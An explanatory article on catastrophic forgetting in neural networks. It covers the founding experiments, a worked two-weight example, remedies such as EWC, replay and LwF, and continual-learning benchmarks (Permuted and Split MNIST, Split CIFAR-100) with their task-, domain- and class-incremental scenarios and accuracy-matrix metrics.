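# Catastrophic Forgetting Benchmarks for Image and Graph Classification, and What They Miss for Agents

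## What catastrophic forgetting is and why it happens

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on earlier material when it trains on later material. For example, a network that can tell cats from dogs may lose that skill if its next round of training contains only cars and lorries. The problem is central to continual learning, which is learning from data that arrives over time, without free access to all earlier data. People do this well, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) observed that deep networks had almost none of this ability, even where they matched people at other things.

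Researchers usually measure forgetting by splitting a labelled image dataset, or a graph of linked items, into segments called tasks, training a network on one task at a time, and retesting it on the earlier ones. An agent, a program that acts and learns from the results, can forget too, but its experience rarely arrives in labelled segments. Understanding why forgetting happens makes it easier to judge how well these benchmarks measure it in agents.

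### Shared weights

A neural network computes an answer by multiplying the numbers in its input by adjustable numbers called weights, adding up the products and passing the sums through simple functions, usually over many layers. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the answer is from the right one. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a network with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation computes that direction for every weight.

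A network spreads what it learns from one example across many weights, and each weight serves many examples. This sharing lets the network give sensible answers to new inputs, but it also means that old answers aren't stored separately. When gradient descent changes a weight to improve the answer to the current example, it also changes any older answer that depended on that weight.

### The experiments that named the problem

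Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the first of two founding studies in 1989, calling the effect "catastrophic interference". They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2, and kept testing it on the ones. According to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones right.

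Researchers who worked with such networks expected new learning to disturb the old somewhat, but the speed and completeness of the loss surprised them. McCloskey and Cohen compared a network with people by repeating a human memory experiment from 1959. In that experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually, and they could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right. Its input included a signal for which list to recall, so confusion between the two tasks does not explain the failure.

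Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same fault with a different design. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as output, and followed the standard procedure for testing human recognition memory, in which items are studied one after another and retention is then tested. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Unlike people, they also didn't get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with memories already in place and one with added context, but none solved both problems.

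These networks were small, and much of the material they learned was arbitrary, which is close to the worst case. French describes later work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. The network then learned new items without catastrophic interference, presumably because they resembled what it already handled. The severity of forgetting therefore depends on the material and the network's earlier training, as well as on the learning algorithm.

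How much a network appears to forget also depends on how forgetting is measured. The founding studies counted an item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its old target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured "savings", which is how much faster a network relearns old material than it first learned it. They found that networks that had seemingly lost everything could often recover it after very little retraining. French adds that later work found cases where the loss was deeper and a little retraining did not reverse it.

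### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows the mechanism and is small enough to work through by hand. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, it outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the target.

Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Both weights start at 0. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises the weights equally until they sum to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The model's output for it is initially 0.5, so gradient descent lowers $w_1$ to 0. It doesn't change $w_2$, because that weight is multiplied by 0. The weights are now (0, 0.5), and the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

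| Stage | Weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then training on B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on A and B together | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The weights (0, 1) in the last row solve both tasks perfectly, so lack of capacity cannot be why the model forgot. It forgot because (0, 1) and (0, 0.5) both have zero loss on B, and gradient descent on B's data reached (0, 0.5), which is closer to where training on B began.

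Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed this behaviour for linear models of any size that have more weights than a single task can pin down. Trained to convergence on task $t$, such a model ends at

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t,$$

where $X_t$ holds the task's inputs and $y_t$ its targets. In words, among all the weights that fit the current task exactly, gradient descent finds the ones nearest to the previous weights. Earlier tasks enter only through the starting point.

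The formula also explains why some pairs of tasks interfere more than others. Suppose B's input had been (1, −1), at a right angle to A's. Training on B would then raise one weight exactly as much as it lowered the other, so their sum would stay at 1 and the model would still fit A, whatever B's target was. If B had instead repeated A's example, the weights would not have changed. Evron and colleagues prove that, after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst at intermediate angles, such as the 45 degrees between A's input (1, 1) and B's original input (1, 0).

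Repeating the tasks reduces forgetting. A second round of A and then B takes the two-weight model to (0, 0.75), which halves the error on A, and each further round halves it again. Evron and colleagues show that when a fixed set of tasks keeps recurring, in a cycle or at random, the average loss over the tasks seen so far shrinks towards zero if one setting of the weights fits them all. Without that repetition, they can construct a sequence on which forgetting is as bad as possible. A benchmark that shows each task only once is therefore a harsher test than many real streams of data.

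Extra capacity can reduce forgetting, as *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) shows for a two-task linear model. One possible reason is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so updates for one task may interfere less with the other. But McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of units in their network, the learning rate and the amount of initial training, and none of these changes reduced interference to a satisfactory level.

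Forgetting is less orderly in deep networks than in linear models. French describes training as movement through weight-space, the space of all possible settings of the weights, and argues that it contains "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights ruins what the network had learned. The two-weight model loses half of one answer, but a network that crosses a weight cliff can lose nearly everything, as the one trained on addition did.

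### Stability, plasticity and two reference points

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the network's weights, but then the network can't learn anything new. French calls the problem of building a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it the stability–plasticity problem. Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new things, and stability is the ability to retain what was learned before. A network can also lose plasticity through long training alone, which is a separate problem that matters most for agents that run for a long time.

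Perfect stability is not always the right goal. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pushes boxes whose hidden contents shift their centre of mass. Where the robot's early policy was based on sparse data and fitted poorly, it should change, and a method that keeps it fixed to prevent forgetting does harm.

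The basic test of forgetting needs only two tasks, A and B. The experimenter trains a network on A, measures its accuracy on A, trains it on B without A's data, and then measures its accuracy on A again. The drop in accuracy on A is the forgetting. The experimenter also needs to report accuracy on B, because a network frozen after training on A would show no forgetting but would not have learned B.

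Two reference points help in interpreting such numbers. The lower one is usually plain sequential training, which means training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper one is usually joint training, on all tasks at once. In the two-weight model, joint training minimizes $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + w_1^2$, which is zero only at (0, 1). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a network trained on interleaved data from all tasks does not forget, because gradient descent can adjust the weights for every task together. But this requires all the data to be available at the same time, which continual learning rules out.

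French reports a parallel in rats. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then, in a second phase, after 8 seconds. When the experimenters switched back to 40 seconds, these rats adjusted no faster than they had to the first switch. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could move between them quickly. One reasonable interpretation, according to French, is that the first group lost what they had learned about the 40-second interval when they learned the 8-second one. A simple backpropagation network would produce the same pattern.

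### Three families of remedy

Methods against forgetting try to approach the result of joint training without its data requirements. Most belong to one of three families.

**Regularization methods** add a penalty to the loss for changing weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. Write $a_i$ for the value that weight $w_i$ has at the end of training on task A. EWC then trains on task B with the loss

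$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The second pulls each weight $w_i$ back towards its old value $a_i$, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare to the pull of a spring. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring. $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines $F_i$ by taking the derivative, with respect to $w_i$, of the log-probability that the network gives to the right answer, squaring it, and averaging over the data.

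The method depends on penalizing changes to some weights more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on a sequence of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of what it had learned on the first task, A, but left too little freedom to learn the next task, B, properly. When the penalty on each weight was scaled by its Fisher value, the network learned B and retained A.

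The two-weight model is a hard case for EWC. Task A depends equally on both weights, so EWC penalizes changes to them equally. With $F_1 = F_2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, training on B settles at (0.25, 0.5), which gives 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, an error of 0.25 on each. Changing $\lambda$ only moves the error from one task to the other. No value of $\lambda$ reaches (0, 1), because the penalty holds $w_2$ at 0.5 and nothing in task B pushes it up. The full Fisher matrix would capture the fact that $w_2$ can rise to make up for a fall in $w_1$, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which is impractical for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead rely on the network's size, since a network with many surplus weights probably has a good solution for B close to its solution for A.

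EWC has other weaknesses. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Huszár questioned the penalty for longer sequences in 2018. Mitchell and colleagues add that the penalty fits poorly with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. EWC assumes that the old task's loss has fixed curvature, but the curvature of cross-entropy varies with the weights. Other regularization methods penalize changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, a technique known as knowledge distillation.

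**Replay** mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. In the two-weight model, keeping A's single example and training on it alongside B amounts to joint training and yields (0, 1). Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that in their setting the stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

**Separate parameters** remove the weight sharing that causes forgetting. Each task gets its own weights, either in a separate network or in units added to an existing one, and later training doesn't change them. The model then grows with every task, and what it learns on one helps less with the next. Testing also requires choosing the right set of weights for each example. This is trivial if the experimenter reveals which task the example belongs to. Otherwise the network has to infer the task from the input, which can be harder than the classification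 itself.

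## How a labelled image dataset becomes a sequence of tasks

An ordinary labelled image dataset is a set of pictures, each paired with the name of what it shows. Standard training samples from the whole set at random, so an experimenter who wants to test forgetting has to create tasks from it and choose their order.

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) identifies two operations that experimenters commonly use to make the tasks. Permutation scrambles the images, so that every task has the same classes but different inputs. Permuted MNIST is the standard example. Splitting divides the classes among the tasks without changing the images, and its standard examples are Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100.

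### Permuted MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, labelled from 0 to 9. For each task in Permuted MNIST, the experimenter draws one random reordering of the pixel positions and applies it to every image. For example, the reordering for task 2 might move the top-left pixel to the centre in every image. The scrambled images look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network can learn them as easily as the originals because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this design partly because every task is equally hard but needs a different solution.

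Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, used only two such tasks to study a different question, whether a network could learn a new input format while reusing concepts it already had, such as pen strokes. They compared this to a Spanish speaker learning Italian, who keeps the grammar and replaces the words. The networks more or less managed both tasks, but apparently not by reusing concepts in this way. Their first-layer weights looked almost the same after training moved to the new task, which suggested that the higher layers had adapted to the scrambled input instead.

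Later researchers extended the pair into a longer sequence and used it to compare methods for reducing forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a digit sequence of this kind, and *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) used one with ten tasks. Researchers still use the test. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the EWC experiments on Permuted MNIST and on Rotated MNIST, which rotates the digits instead of scrambling them. They confirmed that EWC forgets much less than plain sequential training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

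### Split MNIST

Zenke and colleagues also introduced Split MNIST. They divided the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, 8 and 9. The network trains on about 12,000 images of 0s and 1s, then on images of 2s and 3s, and so on, without reusing images from earlier tasks.

"Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence" gave each two-digit task its own pair of output units, called a head, and computed the loss only over the current task's digits to avoid interference between digits at the output layer. With plain sequential training, average accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance, which is 50% for two possible answers. It fell only slightly with the paper's regularization method, synaptic intelligence (SI), which measures a weight's importance by how much it has contributed to lowering the loss. Later comparisons showed that much of this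 success depended on the separate heads.

### Split CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a protocol for it because researchers had not agreed on one. Under this protocol, researchers put the classes in a random order, divide them into equal batches, and train a network on one batch at a time. After each batch, they test the network on every class it has seen so far.

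The iCaRL experiments split a 100-class dataset into batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, which gave sequences of 50, 20, 10, 5 or 2 tasks. The results for each version are averages over ten runs with different class orders. Unlike the method Zenke and colleagues tested, iCaRL can keep old examples, up to a limit of 2,000 images in total. It divides this limit equally among the classes seen so far, so it can keep 200 images per class after ten classes but only 20 after all hundred.

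| Benchmark | Used by | Tasks | Classes per task | Old examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues | 2 | 10 | None |
| Permuted MNIST | Zenke and colleagues | 10 | 10 | None |
| Split MNIST | Zenke and colleagues | 5 | 2 | None |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 50, 20, 10, 5 or 2 | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | Up to 2,000 images |

The number of classes per task has a large effect on the score. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the tests in a run, iCaRL scored 68.6% with 50 classes per task, 64.1% with 10 and 57.0% with 2. A comparison method that stored no examples fell from 64.5% to 44.4% to 11.7%. Scores fell even though runs with small tasks include more tests in which the network has only a few classes to choose from. iCaRL's lead therefore grew from 4 points with 50 classes per task to 45 points with 2, so a "Split CIFAR-100"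 result means little without the number of classes per task.

Later papers added more variants. *Dynamic Feature Learning and Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) uses two common ones, either dividing the classes equally into 5, 10 or 20 tasks, or training on 50 classes first and then adding the rest 10, 5 or 2 at a time. In both cases it keeps 20 images per class. Starting with half the classes probably makes the sequence easier, since the network can learn general visual features from a broad sample before new classes are added. Zenke and colleagues had earlier used all of CIFAR-10, a separate ten-class dataset, as the first task, followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each.

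Experimenters usually group the classes at random, so a task has no theme. In *Tree-CNN* (2018), for example, the first task consists of chair, bridge, girl, kangaroo, lawn mower, possum, otter, poppy, sweet pepper and bicycle. Random grouping can also separate classes that look alike. In the same paper, girl is in the first task, man in the second and woman in the sixth, while lion, leopard and tiger are in the second, third and seventh. A different shuffle might put some of these in the same task, where the network could learn to tell them apart.

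Rebuffi and colleagues averaged their results over many shuffles of the classes. A common alternative, according to the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), is to shuffle the classes with a fixed random seed, 1993. This makes papers easier to compare, but their results then cover only one of a vast number of possible sequences.

Within each task, the model is trained in the ordinary way, with many passes over the task's shuffled images. In the Split MNIST experiments in *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), each task lasted 2,000 training steps of 128 images, or about 21 passes over its data. In the paper's Split CIFAR-100 experiments, each task lasted about 256 passes. The data changes only at the task boundaries, and methods such as EWC need to know where these are, because EWC measures the importance of each weight when a task ends. Hsu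 and colleagues object that real applications usually don't provide this information.

### The three scenarios

The experimenter also chooses how to test the network after training. For the same network trained on the same sequence, the test can be easy or very hard, depending on what information comes with each test image and which answers are allowed. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts the possibilities into three groups.

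In the **task-incremental** scenario, the network receives an image and the identity of its task, and chooses only among that task's classes. Van de Ven and colleagues compare this to learning several musical instruments, since a player always knows which one they are playing.

In the **domain-incremental** scenario, the network receives only the image. Every task has the same set of answers, so the network doesn't need to work out which task the image came from. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is an example.

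In the **class-incremental** scenario, the network also receives only the image, but each task has its own classes and the network must choose among all the classes seen so far. A system that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must tell a cat from a cow.

Van de Ven and colleagues also define the scenarios by the function that the network has to learn. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of answers within a task. The functions are then

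$$\text{task-incremental: } \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}, \qquad \text{domain-incremental: } \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}, \qquad \text{class-incremental: } \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}.$$

In the task-incremental case, the model receives the task's identity as part of its input. In the class-incremental case, its output must identify the task. In the domain-incremental case, the task's identity is not part of the input or the output.

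Suppose a network has trained on all five tasks of Split MNIST and is then tested on a handwritten 3, which belonged to task 2 along with the digit 2.

| Scenario | What the network receives | Allowed answers | Right answer | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and "task 2" | 2 or 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | The image | Even or odd | Odd | 50% |
| Class-incremental | The image | Any digit from 0 to 9 | 3 | 10% |

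In the domain-incremental version, the experimenter relabels each digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd, so that all five tasks have the same two answers. A network that mistakes a 3 for a 5 still gets the answer right, because both are odd, but one that mistakes it for an 8 gets it wrong. Both mistakes count as errors in the class-incremental version, and neither can happen in the task-incremental version, because 5 and 8 are not among the allowed answers.

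Permuted MNIST fits the domain-incremental scenario most naturally, because the network must classify a scrambled digit without being given the pixel reordering that produced it. But van de Ven and Tolias show that any sequence of clearly separated tasks can take all three forms. In the task-incremental form of Permuted MNIST, the network also receives the identity of the reordering. In the class-incremental form, it must identify both the digit and the reordering, which makes 100 possible answers for ten tasks.

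The scenarios do not cover all of the experimenter's choices. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that the scenarios do not specify where the task boundaries fall, and that moving the boundaries also changes the measured forgetting.

### How methods score in each scenario

Van de Ven and colleagues tested the same methods in all three scenarios on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, keeping the network and training schedule as similar as possible across methods. They randomly assigned classes to tasks for each run, with ten tasks of ten classes for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, they pretrained the network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, on CIFAR-10 and froze them, so only the later layers could forget.

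Two of the methods, EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), are regularization methods. LwF protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before a new task begins, it saves a copy of the network. For each new image, it records the probabilities that the copy assigns to the earlier classes, then trains the network to predict the new label while reproducing those probabilities. LwF therefore needs no old images, since it uses the 2s and 3s of the current task to preserve what the network learned about 0s and 1s.

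Experience replay, the replay method in the comparison, stored 100 images per class. The figures below are accuracy after the last task, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | Split MNIST: task | Split MNIST: domain | Split MNIST: class | Split CIFAR-100: task | Split CIFAR-100: domain | Split CIFAR-100: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
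| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| LwF | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Experience replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

On Split MNIST, joint training scores at least 98% in every scenario, so telling ten digits apart is barely harder for this network than telling two apart when all the data is available at once. The large differences in the other rows come from learning the digits in sequence.

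EWC almost matches joint training when the network receives the task identity. Without it, EWC does little better than plain sequential training. Its class-incremental score of 20.6% is close to the roughly 20% that a network would score by recognizing the last two digits perfectly and getting the other eight wrong. On CIFAR-100, a network that recognizes only the last ten classes would score at most 10%, and EWC scores 8.2%.

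LwF fails on class-incremental Split MNIST, but on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 it scores more than three times as high as plain training. Experience replay performs best of the three overall, though on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 it scores 12 points below joint training.

Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern in separate experiments on Split MNIST. Their EWC scored 97.7% in the task-incremental scenario, 58.9% in the domain-incremental scenario and 19.8% in the class-incremental scenario, while replay of about 1,100 stored images scored 99.4%, 95.2% and 90.8%.

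Even EWC's good task-incremental result depends on careful tuning. Several earlier papers had reported poor results for it on that version of Split MNIST, but Van de Ven and Tolias found that it needed a penalty several orders of magnitude stronger than researchers usually tried. They attribute this to the gradients, which are almost zero by the end of each task because telling two digits apart is so easy. EWC computes the importance of each weight from those gradients, so its penalty is tiny unless the experimenter scales it up.

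Replay also has limits, especially when it generates old examples instead of storing them. Deep generative replay trains a second network to imitate earlier images. In van de Ven and colleagues' class-incremental tests, it reached 90.4% accuracy on Split MNIST but only 9.7% on Split CIFAR-100, where the images are much harder to imitate.

### Why regularization fails when the task is unknown

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that in the class-incremental scenario, a network needs to do more than preserve what it learned on earlier tasks. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and then learns to tell 2 from 3 without forgetting the first task, has still not been trained to tell 1 from 2. No batch of training data contained both digits, and no term in the loss rewarded separating them. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this problem inter-task confusion.

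A made-up example shows how a network can pass one test and fail the other with the same outputs. For each image, a classifier computes a score $z_k$ for every class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the sum runs over the allowed classes. Suppose that a handwritten 3 gets a score of 1 for "2", 3 for "3", 5 for "9" and 0 for every other digit. In the task-incremental scenario, only "2" and "3" are allowed, so the network gives "3" a probability of 88% and answers correctly. In the class-incremental scenario, "9" gets 83% and "3" only 11%. The network still ranks "3" above "2", but this no longer helps.

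Separate heads do not prevent this. If training compares only the scores for "2" and "3", adding 10 to both leaves their probabilities and the loss unchanged. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether one head's scores should be higher or lower than another's, so comparing scores across heads is close to meaningless.

Training all the outputs together makes the scores comparable in principle, but it creates a different problem. Farquhar and Gal (2018) explain in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* that the derivative of the loss at output $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. When the network trains on 8s and 9s, the target for "3" is 0 on every image. Gradient descent therefore keeps pushing the score for "3" down, and no image of a 3 pushes it back up. The new classes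 gain at the expense of the old ones, which Masana and colleagues call task-recency bias. They also report that, without stored examples, a network forgets significantly less if the loss covers only the current task's classes. This is what one would expect if the downward push causes much of the forgetting.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 in batches of ten classes, then tabulated which class each network predicted for each test image. The network trained without any measure against forgetting predicted only classes from the last batch. Their adaptation of LwF also favoured recent batches, but less strongly. A network whose feature layers they froze after the first batch favoured the first ten classes. Only iCaRL, which stores examples, spread its predictions almost evenly across the classes.

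Farquhar and Gal argue that EWC's penalty, which should resist the push against old classes, is overwhelmed at the start of each new task. The network confidently mistakes the new digits for old ones, which produces very large gradients compared with the penalty. But in their experiments with variational continual learning (VCL), a Bayesian relative of EWC, multiplying the penalty by 10, 100 or 1,000 did not significantly improve accuracy. They concluded that the penalty probably also pulls the weights in the wrong direction.

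In their most informative experiment, they trained networks on Split MNIST with all the outputs shared, exactly as in the class-incremental scenario, but at test time ignored every output that did not belong to the image's own task. Methods that had failed the usual class-incremental test succeeded on this one. The networks could still tell 0 from 1, but they could not reliably tell those digits from later ones. A low class-incremental score is therefore not good evidence that a network has lost what it learned on each earlier task.

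Replay trains the network to distinguish old classes from new ones directly. When a batch contains stored 3s and new 9s, telling them apart lowers the loss, and training on the 3s raises the score for that class again. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested an alternative, a classifier that learns a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model best fits the test image. Learning a new class doesn't change the existing models, so recent classes gain no advantage. This classifier reached 46.8% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, close to the 49.8% of joint training and well above experience replay.

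Missing comparisons can also help explain the poor domain-incremental scores on Split MNIST. Every task there contains both answers, so neither can become more recent than the other. However, a 3 and an 8 look alike, need opposite answers and never appear in the same batch. If this is the cause, EWC should do much better on Permuted MNIST, where the tasks share their answers but their images can't be confused. In the domain-incremental scenario, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% accuracy for EWC on Permuted MNIST, against 64.0% on Split MNIST.

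### How easy variants hid the failure

Farquhar and Gal warned in 2018 that the most popular tests made regularization methods look better than they were. Most papers used Split MNIST with separate heads, which requires the task's identity at test time, or Permuted MNIST, where nearly every proposed method did well. They argued that harder images would not fix the problem because it lay in the design of the experiments.

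They proposed that a test should normally have more than two tasks, tasks that resemble each other, outputs shared by all tasks, no task labels at test time, and no unrestricted access to old data. Class-incremental Split MNIST, which they call single-headed, is the simplest test that meets all these conditions. On it, EWC and VCL classified only the most recent task correctly, while a generative replay method performed almost perfectly. With separate heads, all the methods they ran succeeded, so that version of the test could not distinguish between them.

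They then replaced the digits with Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format. Accuracy fell somewhat, but the version with separate heads still did not show a clear difference between regularization and replay. In the single-headed version, the regularization methods still failed after the networks went through the five tasks five times. Repetition reduces forgetting in simple linear models, but here each pass still presented the digits in separate pairs.

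They object to Permuted MNIST because new situations in the real world tend to look confusingly like old ones. A Mars rover may drive onto looser soil, but its sensors won't be randomly rewired. To measure the difference, they trained a network on one task and calculated the entropy of its predictions early in training on the next. Entropy is near zero when a prediction is confident and higher when it spreads over many classes. The average was 0.003 when the next task used new digits and 0.453 when it used scrambled ones. Because predictions on scrambled digits are uncertain, the network makes few confident mistakes, so the gradients stay small and EWC's penalty keeps its influence.

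Permuted MNIST is hard for LwF, though, because LwF uses the current task's images to preserve old knowledge, and images scrambled in one way carry almost no information about images scrambled in another. In the task-incremental scenario, Van de Ven and Tolias found that LwF scored 69.8% on Permuted MNIST, below the 81.8% of plain sequential training, but was among the best methods on Split MNIST. The choice between permuting and splitting can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods, even when the dataset and scenario stay the same.

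The criticism had some effect. According to van de Ven and colleagues, by 2022 researchers seldom used Permuted MNIST, because they considered it too artificial. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, still listed both Permuted MNIST and split tests with separate heads as widely used but flawed evaluations.

Van de Ven and colleagues argue that papers have set too low a bar for success in the task-incremental scenario, though they do not think researchers should abandon it. If the task's identity is always provided, dividing the available weights into small separate networks, one per task, avoids forgetting altogether. Shared weights are worth having only if learning one task helps with another. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-100, the small networks scored 76.8%, slightly more than EWC's 76.3%.

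## The accuracy matrix and the scores computed from it

Researchers retest the network after every task and record the results in a table called the accuracy matrix. This lets them distinguish forgetting a task from learning it poorly in the first place, which they can't do with a single average taken after the last task. Most scores for forgetting and transfer are short formulas applied to this table.

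### The matrix and its main scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the usual version of the accuracy matrix. Each time a model finishes a task, they test it on held-out data from all $T$ tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. A row therefore gives the model's accuracy on every task at one point in training, and a column shows how its accuracy on one task changes as it trains on more tasks.

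The made-up example below has three tasks with two classes each. The tasks share the same two answers, so the model can attempt a task before training on it, and an untrained model scores 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | 55 | not tested |
| After training on task 2 | 97 | 90 | 52 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 92 |

The diagonal (95, 90, 92) gives the model's accuracy on each task just after learning it. Entries below the diagonal give its accuracy when retested on earlier tasks, and entries above it give its accuracy on tasks it has not yet learned.

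**Average accuracy** is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}.$$

Here it is (60 + 75 + 92) / 3, or 75.7%.

**Backward transfer** compares the last row with the diagonal:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

Accuracy on task 1 changed by 60 − 95 = −35 points and accuracy on task 2 by 75 − 90 = −15, so backward transfer, the average of these changes, is −25. The average leaves out the last task because no training followed it. A positive value would mean later training had improved average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

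**Forward transfer** compares the model's accuracy on a task just before training on it with the accuracy $b_j$ of an untrained model:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right).$$

The model scored 5 points above the untrained model on task 2 and 2 points above it on task 3, an average of 3.5 points. This score only makes sense if the model could plausibly classify examples from a task it hasn't seen. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that such transfer is impossible when every task has its own classes, as in Split CIFAR-100.

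Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, added two more scores. Their **forgetting** measure is the drop from the best earlier accuracy on a task to the final one:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right).$$

Accuracy fell from a best of 97 to 60 on task 1, and from 90 to 75 on task 2. These drops of 37 and 15 average 26.

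Backward transfer and forgetting have opposite signs because backward transfer subtracts the old score from the new one, while forgetting subtracts the new score from the old. They differ in size because accuracy on task 1 rose from 95 to 97 while the model trained on task 2, and backward transfer is measured from 95 but forgetting from 97. The best earlier score can't be lower than the score just after training on the task, so forgetting is always at least as large as backward transfer with its sign reversed.

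Chaudhry and colleagues defend the best-score rule with a task whose accuracy goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%. Their measure gives a loss of 30 points, whereas backward transfer gives 20 because it ignores the temporary rise to 80%. However, test scores are noisy, and the highest of many tends to be a lucky one, so measured forgetting can grow simply because the experimenter tests more often.

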